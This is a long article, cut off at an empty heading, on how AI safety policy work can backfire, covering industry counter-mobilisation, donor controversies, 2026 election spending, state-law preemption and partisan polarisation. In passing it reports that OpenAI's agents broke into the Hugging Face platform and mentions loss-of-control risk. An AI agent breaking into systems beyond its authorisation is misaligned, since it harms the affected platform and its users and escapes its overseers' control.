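# How AI governance research and advocacy can backfire

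## What it means for AI policy work to do harm

AI governance research is the study of the laws, standards and institutions that could steer how companies and governments build and use artificial intelligence. Advocacy is any effort to change AI policy or public opinion about AI, from private briefings for legislators' staff to street protests and election advertisements. Most people who do this work want advanced AI to be safer. Some worry about fraud, cyberattacks or lost jobs, while others worry mainly about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Since at least 2023, some people in the field have argued that parts of this work may have increased the risks they hoped to reduce.

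### Who does the work, and who pays

Think tanks and institutes produce much of the research. A typical example is *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, a proposal from the legal research institute LawAI based on the premise that soldiers and civil servants can resist unlawful orders, whereas AI systems doing their jobs might simply obey. Fellowships place early-career specialists in policy jobs. Campaign groups lobby legislators or get citizens to do it. PauseAI US wants a global treaty against building AI that surpasses humans until developers know how to control it, while other groups ask for outside audits of AI companies or legal protection for whistleblowers.

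Donors have their own views about policy. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that was and still is a main funder of the field, published his personal guesses about which US policies would reduce existential risk. He left out export controls on advanced chips, noting that he saw both pros and cons in them. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Redwood Research, the non-profit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from the foundation. Stan adds that the next wave of such money depends on two stock-market listings. Some of the funding for AI safety will therefore arrive only if AI companies prosper.

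Industry money also goes directly into politics, on more than one side. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile account from autumn 2026, names Anthropic as the main funder of Public First, a non-profit that supplies most of a political action committee's money. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) describes Leading the Future, which backs congressional candidates who oppose restrictions on AI and has received money from OpenAI's president and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026) reported that by October 2026 safety-side donors were also funding election races.

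Many of these donors and staff have ties to effective altruism, a loose philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good. Those ties are a political issue. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* reports that many in the Trump administration think the movement fuels exaggerated fears about AI, and the Stanford Review alleges that the movement's members made a premeditated effort to win public support for a slowdown.

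### Backfire, net negative and sign

The harms and benefits of a policy effort are measured against the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the effort. An effort *backfires* when it leaves its own goal further away than it would have been otherwise. It is *net negative* when its harms outweigh its benefits, counting all its effects, including those on people and aims the advocates never considered. An effort's *sign* is positive if its total effect is good and negative if its total effect is bad, and *sign uncertainty* means not knowing which.

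Policy work can be net negative without backfiring. Someone who thinks fears of AI catastrophe are unfounded would call a successful campaign to slow development net negative, because the public loses the benefits of faster progress. But that campaign has not backfired, since it achieved its goal. The writers in this debate mostly share the advocates' goal, so they object instead that the work fails by its own standard.

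Much of the confusion comes from running together three outcomes that look alike from a distance.

- **No effect.** Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that closed in 2025, gives the example of the Patients' Bill of Rights. Congress was seriously considering it in the summer of 2001 and dropped it after the attacks of 11 September. Donors to that campaign lost their money, but the campaign did not make patients worse off.
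- **Success with a harmful side effect.** Suppose a safety law leaves only two companies able to build the most powerful systems. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, grants in an interview that DiGiovanni, in *Quotes*, excerpts that a small number of companies is easier to coordinate and to regulate. She then asks what happens once a handful of people hold such a technology, and thinks the historical record on that is bad.
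- **Movement in the wrong direction.** A campaigner warns a government that AI will soon be able to hack anything, and the government decides to build that capability before anyone else does. Mikhail Samin, who campaigns on existential risk, raised this worry about an advocacy group's web page in Samin (2023), *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*. The group changed some of its text after he spoke to its staff.

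The sequence of events rarely shows which of these has occurred. If companies start to lobby against safety rules the month after a legislator introduces a safety bill, the bill may have created the opposition. Green-Lowe argues instead that the companies would have fought such a bill whenever it appeared, so its sponsors changed only the timing. Whether he is right depends on what opponents would have done without a bill, which nobody observes.

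### Why policy work is prone to sign errors

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, contrasts AI with global health in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025. In global health, he says, nearly everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases. In AI, whatever a person is trying to do, some coalition is trying to do the opposite, and a clumsy approach can lead a neutral listener to join it. Escalation also happens in both directions. According to Reuters, a group called Guardrails Alliance formed specifically to counter Leading the Future.

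Policy work can also go wrong because officials decide what a policy tool does once it exists. Karnofsky argues that even giving government the *option* to act later may do harm, because an advocate who helps to create a power cannot know who will hold it or what that person will want. People who are unsure which rules AI needs often propose such options, on the theory that they are at least harmless. Recent American history supports at least his point about unpredictability, since the people who worked on one president's AI safety orders had no control over what the next president did. The Week's *AI* recounted in 2026 how President Trump repealed his predecessor's orders, lifted export controls on AI chips and threatened to sue states that enforced their own AI rules, before his administration changed course and considered an executive order on oversight.

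Companies also adapt to rules, often by meeting only their literal requirements. Samin imagines legislators who care only about AI-assisted bioweapons and jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Developers spend heavily on fixing both, concern fades, and the training of ever more capable systems continues. Campaigners then have to explain to the same legislators that the real danger was something else. The scenario is hypothetical, and the opposite could happen, with a narrow law creating the staff and expertise that a broader one needs, as several people who replied to Samin argued.

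AI policy work could do harm even if nobody reacted badly to it, because many policies either concentrate control over the technology or spread it out, and each direction has its own dangers. Having fewer and more tightly regulated projects makes it easier to prevent AI systems from escaping human control, but also makes it easier for a small group of people to seize power. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, notes that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in two. If a rule cut that chance by a tenth and added one percentage point to the risk of tyranny, the reduction in the risk of losing control would be five points for someone who starts at one in two, but only a hundredth of a point for someone who starts at one in 1,000. Both could reason well and still disagree about whether the rule does more good than harm.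 Karnofsky infers that most work touching policy has a nearly 50% chance of doing net harm.

### Where the main writers stand

Karnofsky's estimate of the odds that AI safety work helps is the one others quote most. Wiblin asked him whether a well-chosen AI project could have 60/40 odds of helping, or whether 51/49 was more realistic. Karnofsky said he tends to think "it's worse than 51/49", and that the figure gets closer to "50+ε%" (ε being a very small amount) the more considerations one learns about. He was talking about the effect of AI safety work in general, including technical research, on the whole long-run future. He accepted that 60/40 could be reasonable for narrower aims. He also agreed that doubling all the work at once would have better than 51/49 odds, since individual errors partly cancel out in a larger sample. This requires the errors to be at least partly independent.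 If most advocates make the same mistake, such as tying the issue to one party, adding more of them makes things worse.

Karnofsky still doesn't advise people to stay out. He thinks AI is probably the most important thing to work on, and near-even odds can still justify effort when the stakes are very large. His estimate is a judgement from experience, not a tally of past projects. His family also has a large stake in Anthropic, where his wife is president. It is hard to say which way that would bias him here, since his doubt applies to his own work as well.

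Anthony DiGiovanni, who compiled *Quotes*, doubts that anyone can weigh an intervention's upsides against its known and unknown downsides precisely enough to call it positive or negative in expectation "without making an arbitrary call". On this view, people don't know enough to justify even Karnofsky's figure of slightly above 50%.

Elias Schmied's *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (2026) covers the possible downsides of the field as a whole. Schmied calls governance interventions high-variance because they could make matters worse through bad regulation, conflict between great powers, political polarisation, or a shift of power towards either authoritarian control or wider misuse. He also lists work that creates a false sense of security and work that speeds up AI itself. His most concrete historical example is that AI safety activity contributed, to varying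 degrees, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all now frontier AI companies.

Schmied does not offer the list as an indictment. In a footnote, he puts the chance that AI safety work has been net positive so far at about 60%, and says the figure has "very low credal resilience", which means that modest new evidence could change it a lot. This is compatible with Karnofsky's coin flip, because Schmied was judging the field's combined record to date, while Karnofsky was estimating the odds for one person choosing one project. Neither estimate is specific to policy work.

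Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, guesses that behind-the-scenes policy work has done more harm than good overall, though he stresses that he is not confident. He sees chip export controls as one driver of the arms race between the United States and China. He thinks responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies voluntarily promise to tie their safeguards to their models' capabilities, achieved little and delayed regulation that would not rely on the companies supervising themselves. He considers the EU's AI Act very bad overall, and he blames President Biden's executive order on AI for helping to polarise the issue by mixing near-term harms with extinction risk. He suspects these efforts share a common problem: people working in private could not be open about why they cared.

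Habryka concedes that the executive order also did a lot of good, and that he is least sure about this item. He also concedes that the effect of advocates' help with drafting the EU Act is much harder to estimate than the quality of the Act. The second concession weakens the case considerably, because a bad law that would have passed anyway is little evidence against the people who tried to improve it. He also wrote with the return of a Republican administration in view, and that administration has since moved part of the way back towards oversight, so any polarisation was less durable than it looked.

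Samin objects to what advocates say. His 2023 essay argued that campaigning for AI rules without explaining existential risk may be net negative. He wrote that regulation with other aims can make it harder to pass the regulation that matters, and that talk of a powerful technology can tempt governments to invest in it. He also argued that advocates lose credibility with technical experts when they stray outside their expertise. He has since added notes saying that he changed his mind and that the essay no longer fully represents his views. In a later comment, he allowed that it might be fine to open a conversation with other risks and then raise existential ones. He added that people in Washington had confirmed some of the specific harms he feared, but he did not say which. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, distrusts government action on AI in general. He thinks it may worsen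 the risks, in which case explaining them more clearly to legislators would not help.

The fullest reply is Green-Lowe (2025), *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of seven posts that includes "Shift Resources to Advocacy Now". Green-Lowe estimates that the field has three governance researchers for every advocate and thinks the ratio is backwards. He argues that radical uncertainty suits the very beginning of a field, and that AI governance is past that point. In his view, the field's best policies amount to making a developer get a second opinion before it releases a billion-dollar model, whether from an auditor, an insurer, a regulator or someone inside the company, such as a safety researcher with whistleblower protection. He thinks any such rule would clearly be better than the present near-absence of rules. He admits that rude or incompetent advocates can do harm but thinks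 basic courtesy prevents it. He takes partisan division more seriously, and his answer to it is about four hours of training per person and an insistence on co-sponsors from both parties. He told a sceptical reader that "Bipartisan advocacy is harmless".

Green-Lowe and Habryka disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both think it was a mistake to go around Congress to the Biden White House, and Green-Lowe says that attempts to bypass legislators predictably backfire. They still disagree about how much policy work can meet Green-Lowe's conditions. His claim of harmlessness covers only the danger of partisan division. A bill with sponsors from both parties could still favour large companies or be badly drafted, and he has to argue those points separately. He also had an interest in the answer, since his series opened with an appeal for donations to his organisation.

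Events in 2026 have given defenders of open warnings about AI better evidence. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz described lawmakers seeking out people who warn of existential risk after the Hugging Face attack, including half a dozen members of Congress who dropped in on a single meeting. Such accounts are evidence against the idea that open warnings drive politicians away, but they are little help in judging whether the resulting laws will do any good. The same post also reports that AI ranks only 22nd among 39 issues that matter to voters.

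These writers fear that AI policy work can do harm in several ways. Safety campaigns and their donors can provoke companies and investors into organising against them, and public campaigns can tie a cause to one political party. Advocates can lose trust by overstating what they know or hiding their motives. Warnings about powerful AI can push companies and governments to hurry, as can analysis that presents China as a rival about to win. Chip export controls are the most disputed example. Rules can shelter large companies from smaller competitors, and weak or badly aimed rules can leave the public less safe than before. Anyone who funds or evaluates policy work must therefore estimate the chance that an effort made things worse and weigh it against the good the effort may have done.

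## Opposition provoked by safety campaigns and their donors

Counter-mobilisation happens when a policy or campaign leads its opponents to organise. In US AI policy, the process has had four parts. Advocates won, or seemed about to win, something visible, such as a state safety law or a presidential order. Companies and investors who stood to bear the cost decided it was worth fighting. Critics found a way to discredit the advocates, mostly by asking who paid them. Opponents then funded candidates and pressed Congress to override state rules. These parts overlapped and their order varied. For example, the industry's allies asked Congress to block state AI laws before anyone had set up a large AI election fund.

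Opponents who were going to organise anyway don't count as a backfire.

### What makes a backlash likely

The political scientist Eric Patashnik argues in *Countermobilization* (2023) that American policies provoke a backlash when they impose losses, overreach or threaten arrangements that people value. His earlier article, *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State* (2022), also counts resistance to an attempted change as backlash, so a bill can provoke a backlash without becoming law.

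SoRelle (2025), in *Countermobilization*, a review of Patashnik's book, lists three conditions that he thinks must coincide. Opponents need a motive, which usually comes from a policy that shifts costs or benefits noticeably against them. They need the means, such as money and organisation, to keep up a long fight. And they need opportunities, meaning places in the political system where officials will listen to them.

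AI regulation meets all three conditions. A safety rule for frontier developers imposes costs on a few companies and their investors, while the benefit, a lower chance of disaster, is spread thinly over everyone. Those companies and investors have a lot of money, and American politics gives them many places to fight. If they lose in a state legislature, they can try Congress, the White House, a federal agency or the courts, and by the end of 2026 they or their allies had tried all of these.

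Still, not every policy provokes a backlash. Patashnik's cases include some that met little resistance, such as the government bailout of savings and loan associations. He also thinks that backlashes usually involve both the grassroots and elites. To see how common they are, he coded 1,932 *New York Times* articles from 1960 to 2019 that mentioned a "backlash" over domestic policy. Three of the five years with the highest counts were 2016, 2017 and 2019, and most of the backlashes with a clear ideological direction were conservative. The count is a rough indicator, as he says himself, and journalists may simply have started using the word more. But if he is right, any ambitious new regulation in the 2020s would have faced organised opposition, however tactful its supporters were.

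Political scientists have long expected groups that face concentrated costs to lobby hard, and SoRelle questions whether a business group that mobilises to avoid losing resources is part of a backlash. She would reserve the word for cases where people fear losing status. On that definition, much of the AI industry's response is ordinary interest-group politics. It would then be a predictable result of regulating companies at all, and weak evidence that safety advocates made an avoidable mistake.

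### The story about donors

Journalists and academics, rather than AI companies, first made the donors a public issue. In October 2023 Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology specialists in government. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each of them had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A 1970 law allowed the arrangement, and other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also fund congressional fellows.

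Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies made the story damaging. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, and its head of AI governance, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest. Two computer scientists, Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, feared that talk of human extinction would distract Congress from harms that AI was already causing.

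Those named in the report disputed much of this. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said the programme did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the foundation had played no active role in choosing or placing fellows, and denied that money motivated its work. But Politico had found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document saying that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview.

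Raji and Venkatasubramanian wanted Congress to deal with bias, misinformation and privacy problems in AI, but opponents of regulation soon used the same facts for a different purpose.

The first congressional response was mild. Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had just set up an AI Safety Institute. According to COSSA's *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding*, the lawmakers complained that AI safety research suffered from self-referential findings and a lack of rigorous critique, and asked for a briefing. A news report, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, connected their letter to RAND, a think tank that had taken Open Philanthropy money. The lawmakers asked NIST to hold the research to normal scientific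 standards, a reasonable request that many safety researchers would support.

Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, was much more hostile in a letter of 13 September 2024 to RAND's president, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited Politico's reporting that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts for President Biden's executive order on AI. Cruz argued that the order would protect established AI companies, and he tied it to what he called the administration's censorship of social media. He demanded the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order, and of anyone there whom another organisation had paid since January 2021. Some of his claims went well beyond the evidence. For example, he called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, although most of its money came from Moskovitz and his wife.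 But RAND did help with the drafting, as Matheny had acknowledged, though a RAND spokesperson later described the staff's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that by November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk and traced more than $1 billion of their funding to a few donors, of which Open Philanthropy is by far the largest. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

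The poll is weak evidence for his claim, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides their philanthropists. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied with the better point that most people who fear AI worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the subjects that the billionaires pay to publicise. If the donors were trying to make the public fear extinction, their spending achieved little. Their influence on officials, which Politico had documented in detail, was much greater.

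Donors have tried to make themselves harder to criticize. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* notes that in 2025 Moskovitz transferred his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The Examiner still ran its critical article after the transfer and the foundation's change of name. The donor story gave hostile politicians an explanation for why experts wanted regulation, but the damage is hard to measure. The letters contained only requests for briefings and documents, and it is difficult to identify a bill that failed because of them.

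### From lobbying to election money

Election spending on AI began in earnest in August 2025 with the launch of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's aims as light regulation and a single national AI rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of Andreessen Horowitz each gave $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the largest donors.

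The network took its strategy from the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). It built up a very large fund, which it used to punish candidates who favoured rules the industry disliked and to support friendly candidates in both parties. Such a fund can influence even politicians who never face an attack advertisement, because they know about it. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the tech industry, accused Leading the Future of trying to intimidate lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out on AI safety" (Daily Caller News Foundation, *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*).

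Safety advocates responded months later by launching Public First, a network led by the former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, to oppose Leading the Future. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money not go towards elections, according to Sledge. That condition may matter less than it seems, because a group that receives money for its other work can spend more of its remaining funds on campaigns. Guardrails Alliance followed in June 2026, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

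Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported in June that industry-backed groups had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to influence the debate over AI, and had made the issue more visible to voters in the process. Since voters mostly distrusted AI, the extra attention probably helped the industry's opponents.

### The fight over Alex Bores

The two networks' most expensive contest was the 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York safety law for developers of the most powerful AI models. Newsday (2026) reported that his legislation had angered Leading the Future, which spent more than $7 million on advertisements against him before the vote. Bores warned that the attack would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI.

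Most accounts agree that Leading the Future had spent about $8 million by the end. Estimates of the safety side's spending vary much more. West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* puts Public First Action's spending for Bores at around $11 million, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* puts the whole Public First network's at roughly $13 million. Stan gives about $15 million, and Fortune (2026) gives $19 million for all the pro-safety super PACs together. Sledge's analysis of Federal Election Commission filings shows the two networks spending a combined $21.3 million for and against Bores, which is close to the NOTUS figure plus Leading the Future's $8 million. Bores lost, although the safety side spent more than Leading the Future by all of these estimates.

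Leading the Future could claim to have beaten the legislator who wrote a safety law, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Fortune quotes him telling both AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, had chosen Lasher as his successor, and a super PAC funded solely by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg supported him. Lasher won with 39% of the vote in a crowded field, and there is no good way to tell whether Bores would have won without the attacks. If the aim was to elect someone friendlier to the industry, the $8 million achieved very little. If the aim was to frighten other legislators, it may have achieved more, but this is hard to measure because there is no record of the bills they decided not to introduce.

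Leading the Future also lost support because of the victory. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected strongly to the group's role in the race. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not donate again. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan.

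### What the November results can show

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concluded that pro-AI super PACs had struggled to turn their spending into victories. Spending totals again vary by source. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that Public First says it spent more than $63 million. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, counts only $79 million for all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. The gap is probably due in part to spending outside congressional races, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Florida's race for governor.

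Leading the Future supported 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, and Public First supported 17, of whom ten won. These win rates are almost useless as a measure of influence, because Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) uses Fairshake's record to show how misleading such rates can be. Fairshake's spokesman claimed success in about 92% of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races where they were clear or likely favourites, but only ten of the 18 competitive races. White found the same pattern for AI super PACs. They never lost in safe races, but most of the money they spent on competitive races backed losing candidates.

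The largest loss was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Safety groups saw the result as a rejection of the AI industry, and Carson called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

The Democratic wave makes that reading difficult to confirm. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 259 House seats for the Democrats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. A Republican who lost a close race may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI. Republicans backed by Public First lost as well, and Stan, citing Fortune's tally of the closest races, reports that most Republicans with support from either camp lost. The wave must also have helped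 the Democrats whom Public First supported, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Voters' dislike of data centres was part of the wave in some places, so one can't cleanly separate the wave from AI as an issue.

Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, and the campaign-finance experts he spoke to thought the super PACs had realised how unpopular AI had become. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, relaying a report by TechCrunch, gives a more mundane explanation, that Leading the Future considered primaries a more effective place to build name recognition and shape candidates' views on AI. Primaries are also a better test of AI money, because the candidates belong to the same party and a national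 wave can't decide between them. But the Bores race accounts for $21.3 million of the $50.7 million in primary spending in Sledge's analysis, which leaves little else to learn from.

Winning candidates did not always do what their backers hoped. Byron Donalds, the Republican whom Leading the Future supported for governor of Florida, endorsed state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. Still, blocking legislation takes fewer allied legislators than passing it. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The Democrats have 56, and a Republican president can veto any bill that passes.

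### The push to override state laws

Preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject, would undo far more safety work than the defeat of one candidate. In 2025 Republicans tried to include a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That autumn, Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reported that Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language again. According to the American Institute of Physics, Congress considered adding the language to the annual defence bill at the White House's urging and dropped it after bipartisan opposition.

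President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could implicitly override laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objects that neither the president nor the agency has that power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

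Pressure on the states had some effect even without a federal statute. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and the state replaced the law in May 2026 before any court had ruled. Colorado's legislators may also have had their own reasons for the change. The Center complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". In Connecticut, an industry trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it.

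The main proposal in Congress came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that their draft would override state laws for three years and that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would apply only to developers training models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on them for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, which are among the things state safety laws most often require.

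The election prompted Trahan to release an outline on 19 November that would turn the bill's preemption clause into a floor, so that stricter state laws would survive and the federal law would override only weaker ones. Lau and colleagues note that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel on 1 December, the trade association's president, Matt Schruers, argued that companies need one standard across all 50 states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected even to a three-year override, calling three years "a lifetime in AI".

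As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding state AI laws, and the leading bill had moved in the states' favour. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan AI laws but calls their scope and timing uncertain under divided government. Preemption could still return through a deal in which the industry accepts federal safety rules in exchange for weaker state ones. Safety advocates disagree about whether to accept such a deal.

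### Would the industry have organised anyway?

Most of the industry's opposition would probably have arisen without safety campaigns or their donors. Crypto investors built Fairshake because regulators threatened their business, without a safety movement of comparable size to provoke them. AI companies had more at stake and a working model to copy. The trade association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, far more than the small groups worried about existential risk could have inspired. Colorado's original law dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems, and it still drew lawsuits. The timing also supports this view. Leading the Future launched the month after the industry's allies lost the vote on the moratorium, when the safety side had no comparable super PAC network. Public First was a response to the industry's money, so it can't have caused it.

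But safety advocates did influence whom the industry attacked and how. They had helped promote SB 1047, which a large part of the industry opposed in 2024. Leading the Future attacked Bores over a frontier safety law, not a bill on deepfakes or hiring software. The $11 million to $19 million from safety donors also helped turn his primary into a national contest between the two sides, which made his defeat more discouraging to other candidates than a little-noticed loss would have been. And Cruz and Sacks could not have told their story about a small circle of wealthy backers if the field's money had come from many unconnected sources.

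This partly supports Green-Lowe's argument that a safety bill affects only the timing of the companies' opposition. He is probably right that they would have fought anyway. His argument is weaker if he means that nothing else changes, since advocates also affect which legislator the companies make an example of and what they can say about the people behind the bill. Donors can limit such criticism by funding openly and avoiding stakes in the companies they want to regulate. They can do little to protect legislators, because anyone who writes an effective AI law becomes a target. Patashnik warns that fear of a backlash can make politicians too timid to address a problem, and advocates who avoided every bill that might anger an AI company would have very few left to support.

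## Public campaigns and partisan division

Companies that fight a safety bill usually stand to lose money from it. Most voters don't, but they may still turn against AI regulation because politicians they dislike support it. Public campaigns especially risk this because they try to get many voters and politicians to take a position, and Americans often adopt their party's positions.

### How an issue becomes partisan

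Partisan division usually starts when a president or the leaders of one party adopt a policy and the leaders of the other party attack it. Voters without a firm opinion then learn which position belongs to their side and adopt it. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz found this pattern in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), using surveys of the same people repeated over time. On most of the issues he studied, voters kept supporting the same politician and changed their views to match, rather than switching to a politician who already shared their views.

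Partisan division makes rules harder to pass and easier to undo. One party rarely has the 60 Senate votes that most bills need. A president who can't get a bill through Congress can issue an executive order, but the next president can revoke it in a day. Rules meant to prevent a rare catastrophe need to stay in force from one president to the next to do much good.

### The October 2023 executive order

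Habryka argues that President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 polarised AI safety by mixing extinction risk with near-term harms. Biden required companies training the largest models, above 10^26 computing operations, to report their safety tests to the government. In the same order, he told agencies to act on algorithmic discrimination, workers' rights, consumer protection and privacy.

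Republican statements partly support him. The party's 2024 platform promised to repeal the order and accused Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, but did not mention extinction or safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later called for AI systems free from "ideological bias".

But the platform also criticized the order for hindering innovation, an objection that could be made to most AI regulation. Trump cancelled dozens of Biden's other orders on the same day, so he would probably have cancelled a narrower AI order too. An order only about extinction might also have lost the support of Democrats who cared about discrimination and jobs. So Biden's choice of topics probably mattered less than his use of an executive order, which no Republican had voted for and any Republican president could revoke.

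Opinion polls offer another check on Habryka's claim. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows how the share of each party's supporters who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life has changed since 2021.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% |
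| 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% |

Pew ran its 2023 survey a few months before Biden signed the order. A year later, concern had fallen by four points among Republicans and had not changed among Democrats. The larger change came after Trump returned to office and embraced the AI industry. Republicans were nine points more likely than Democrats to be concerned in 2024 but seven points less likely in 2026. Since 2023, concern has risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while the views of moderates in both parties have barely changed.

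This is roughly what would happen if voters were reacting to who was president. But it is weak evidence against Habryka, because Pew asked about AI in daily life, not about extinction or regulation. His claim may also be truer of politicians and their staff, whom Pew did not poll.

Trust in government to regulate AI has shifted in a similar way. Pew Research Center (2025) found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI, in a survey taken two months after Trump returned to office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found the same division in February 2026 and described it as a reversal of the parties' earlier positions. The appeal of the federal AI regulator that some advocates want therefore depends partly on who would run it.

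### Where the parties still agree

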